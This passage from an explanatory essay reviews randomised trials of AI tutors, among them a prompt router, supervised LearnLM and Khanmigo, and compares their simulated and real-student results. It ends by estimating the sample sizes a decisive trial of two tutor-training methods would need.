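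In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) come closer to rewarding whole conversations. They trained a small model, called a router, for a Dutch company's homework tutor. Before each conversation, the router uses the subject and topic to pick one of 20 prompts, which the tutor keeps to the end. One prompt has the tutor coach the student step by step, and another has the student teach the AI. GPT-5-mini checks the finished conversation for 14 features, including scaffolding and signs of understanding, and a weighted sum of these is the reward.

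The reward thus covers a whole dialogue, but training changes only one choice among 20 options, made before the tutor writes anything. In reinforcement learning, this is called a multi-armed bandit problem.

With simulated students, the router scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the company's usual prompt. The researchers then randomly assigned real high school students to the router or the usual prompt and analysed 656 conversations with 359 of them. The router no longer had an advantage, scoring 0.565 compared with 0.569 for the usual prompt. The router used with real students had trained in simulation for much less time than the one tested on simulated students, to keep it from fitting the simulator too closely, and had then learned from real conversations.

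The main positive result is that, among the 381 conversations with at least five turns, the router's were about three turns shorter (p = 0.007). Across all 656 conversations, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.63). The router may also have affected which conversations reached five turns, so the students in the two groups may no longer be comparable. And shorter conversations may not mean better tutoring, because a student can stop early after understanding the material or after having had enough.

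The trial found no significant learning gain, but it couldn't have measured one well because most students didn't go on to the formal exercises. The share who did was 19.1% when the router used its preferred prompt and 19.6% with the usual one. It was 28.1% when the router picked prompts partly at random, but that happened in only about a fifth of its conversations, and the difference wasn't significant. Chang and colleagues also report exercise accuracy of 0.76 for students' higher-scoring conversations and 0.70 for the same students' lower-scoring ones, from 56 cases, but this comparison doesn't test the router.

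In simulation, the router favoured asking students to teach the AI, but after contact with real students it switched to step-by-step coaching. Simulated students were apparently more willing to explain things than real ones, and a tutor trained only in simulation would have kept using the wrong method.

### Success now and success later

Google trained LearnLM to tutor, but the training used ratings of single replies. The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested it with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The platform offered help when a student got the first question of a short mathematics unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned students to pre-written hints or chat tutoring, and then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before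 it was sent, and approved 76% of them after changing at most two characters.

| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

When students retried a question, those helped by human tutors outperformed those given hints by 26 percentage points. On the next unit, which covered a new but related topic, the lead was 4.5 points, small enough to be chance. The questions differ, so the drop doesn't measure forgetting alone. But judging the tutoring by the retried question would greatly overestimate how much of the benefit carried over.

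Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next unit than those tutored by humans, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. This result applies to LearnLM supervised by an expert. Students could have LearnLM in one session and a human tutor in the next, so the trial can't show the effect of months with either. It also had no delayed test.

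The human tutors' most common edits to LearnLM's replies, 44% of the total, changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 20% of the edits adjusted the tone. Training with a simulated student is unlikely to correct either fault, because the simulated student never gets bored and leaves. Macina and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own method, which doesn't reward the tutor for building rapport or encouraging the student.

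*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that did include a delay before the test. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used a mathematics practice platform for one class period and took a test about a week later. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two topics, to practice with or without an AI tutor, and to one of two rules for moving on. The AI tutor offered a first step and walked students through their mistakes, while students without it saw only worked solutions. The stricter rule required three correct answers in a row before moving on, while the other let students move on sooner.

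The three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who got three in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference to their scores a week later. A system trained to produce streaks would have adopted this rule and been rewarded for it, with no detectable gain in what students learned.

The AI tutor slowed students down but seemed to help more. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, it raised the chance that the next attempt after a mistake was correct by 8.5 percentage points. On the delayed question matching the first exercise, 40.2% of students with the AI tutor were right, compared with 37.0% without it (p = 0.065). Students with the tutor did no better on the matching question for a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests the difference came from the practice. But the test had only four questions, and the first-exercise result was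 the most favourable of several comparisons, so the evidence for lasting learning is weak. Oreopoulos and colleagues call it suggestive.

Gains don't always fade. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with an ordinary AI chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test right afterwards, and the gain remained a week later. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on their exam, so the students' age and the task probably matter as much as the tutor. Writing an essay on a new topic may give students more reason to ask for explanations than doing a page of exercises.

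### A tutor that students can ignore

Real students often don't send an AI tutor any messages, whereas simulated students answer every one. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. They randomly assigned some grades within each school to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in the daily sessions for students behind in mathematics. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software.

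Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to focus on another figure from the paper, 0.14, which estimates the effect for students who took part for the whole second year. The researchers divided the second-year effect, 0.084, by the 61% of assigned students who were still in the remedial sessions. The estimate is too high if students who had already left kept some of the benefit.

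Neither figure measures the effect of the tutor alone, because the treated grades got it as part of a larger programme. The gains are about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI. Students' limited use of the tutor may explain this. In the second year, 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

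| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task | 9.3% |

When students talked to Khanmigo after a mistake, the median conversation contained three student messages. The practice dialogues used to train tutors can last 16 or 22 turns, so some of what a tutor learns about late turns may rarely come up in classrooms like these. Making Khanmigo open by default in January 2026 did not detectably change how often students wrote to it.

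*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports even lower use of an AI literacy tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the students who were given time to use it independently never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have measured what real students learned from a tutor whose replies were trained with a reward for whole dialogues. Among the closest studies, Macina and colleagues trained a tutor on whole dialogues but tested it only with simulated students, and Yang and colleagues had expert raters judge their trained tutor.

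| Trial | What training changed | What researchers randomised | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Order of problems | Adaptive or fixed order | Unaided exam at the end of the course |
| Chang and colleagues | Choice of prompt | Router or usual prompt | Conversation scores and same-day exercises |
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | Single replies | Hints, human tutor or supervised LearnLM | First question of the next unit |
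| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Nothing; a designed AI tutor | Topic; AI tutor or none; progression rule | Four questions a week later |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Nothing; Khanmigo as supplied | Khan Academy with Khanmigo or usual teaching | School mathematics assessment |

A decisive trial would train two tutors from the same base model, one on comparisons of single replies and the other on a reward for whole dialogues. Both would get the same problems, prompt and interface, and about the same tuning effort. A third group should use the base model with a carefully written prompt, because such a prompt achieved about as much as training did on the TutorMoments benchmark.

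Each student would keep the same tutor for several weeks, since switching tutors between sessions would make their effects hard to separate. The main test would come at least a week after the last session, and students would work without help on new problems that need the same methods. Comparing those results with a test given immediately after the last session would show how much of any difference between the tutors lasts. The tutor should open automatically after a mistake during required practice time, because the trial can't compare tutors that students don't use.

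*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) provides part of a template for trials of training methods. It assigned 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, to one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or an hour of unrelated videos. Students weren't told which AI they had, and no tutor saw the final test questions. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as those with a human tutor. But the test came straight after the lesson. The AI tutors were also general-purpose models with simple prompts, so the results compare products rather than training methods. With roughly 150 sessions per AI tutor, the study could reliably detect a difference between two tutors only if it was at least about 0.3 standard deviations.

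Two trained versions of one model would probably differ by less. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of students needed per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

With d = 0.15, the effect in Taipei, n is about 700. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Students per group |
|---|---|
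| Students randomised individually, d = 0.15 | 700 |
| A test before the trial explains half of the variation in scores | 350 |
| A quarter of students miss the final test | 930 |
| Only half of students really use the tutor | 2,800 |
| Whole classes of 25 randomised, with 15% of the variation lying between classes | 3,200 |
| d = 0.05 | 6,300 |

Randomising whole classes gives less precise estimates than randomising individual students, because classmates' scores resemble one another and each extra student in a class adds less information. The Khanmigo trial randomised whole grades. Its estimate for both years combined has a standard error of 0.035 despite drawing on 2,759 yearly student records, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 or more. Randomising individual students within each class avoids this problem, but classmates may share what their tutors tell them.

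The basic version is feasible. It needs three groups of 930, or fewer than 2,800 students, and Oreopoulos and colleagues individually randomised more than twice that number in one district. The harder problem is that the true difference may be smaller than 0.15. The whole Khan Academy programme produced a gain of about half that size in a year, compared with ordinary remedial teaching. If the true difference between the two tutors is 0.05, a trial with 700 students per group would fail to detect it more than four times in five, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about which training method is better.

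Such a trial could also test the simulated students. Before it began, researchers would have both tutors teach the simulated students and publish the predicted difference in learning. If real students then learned more from the tutor that did worse in simulation, developers would have a direct reason to distrust the simulator, even if its dialogues looked realistic.
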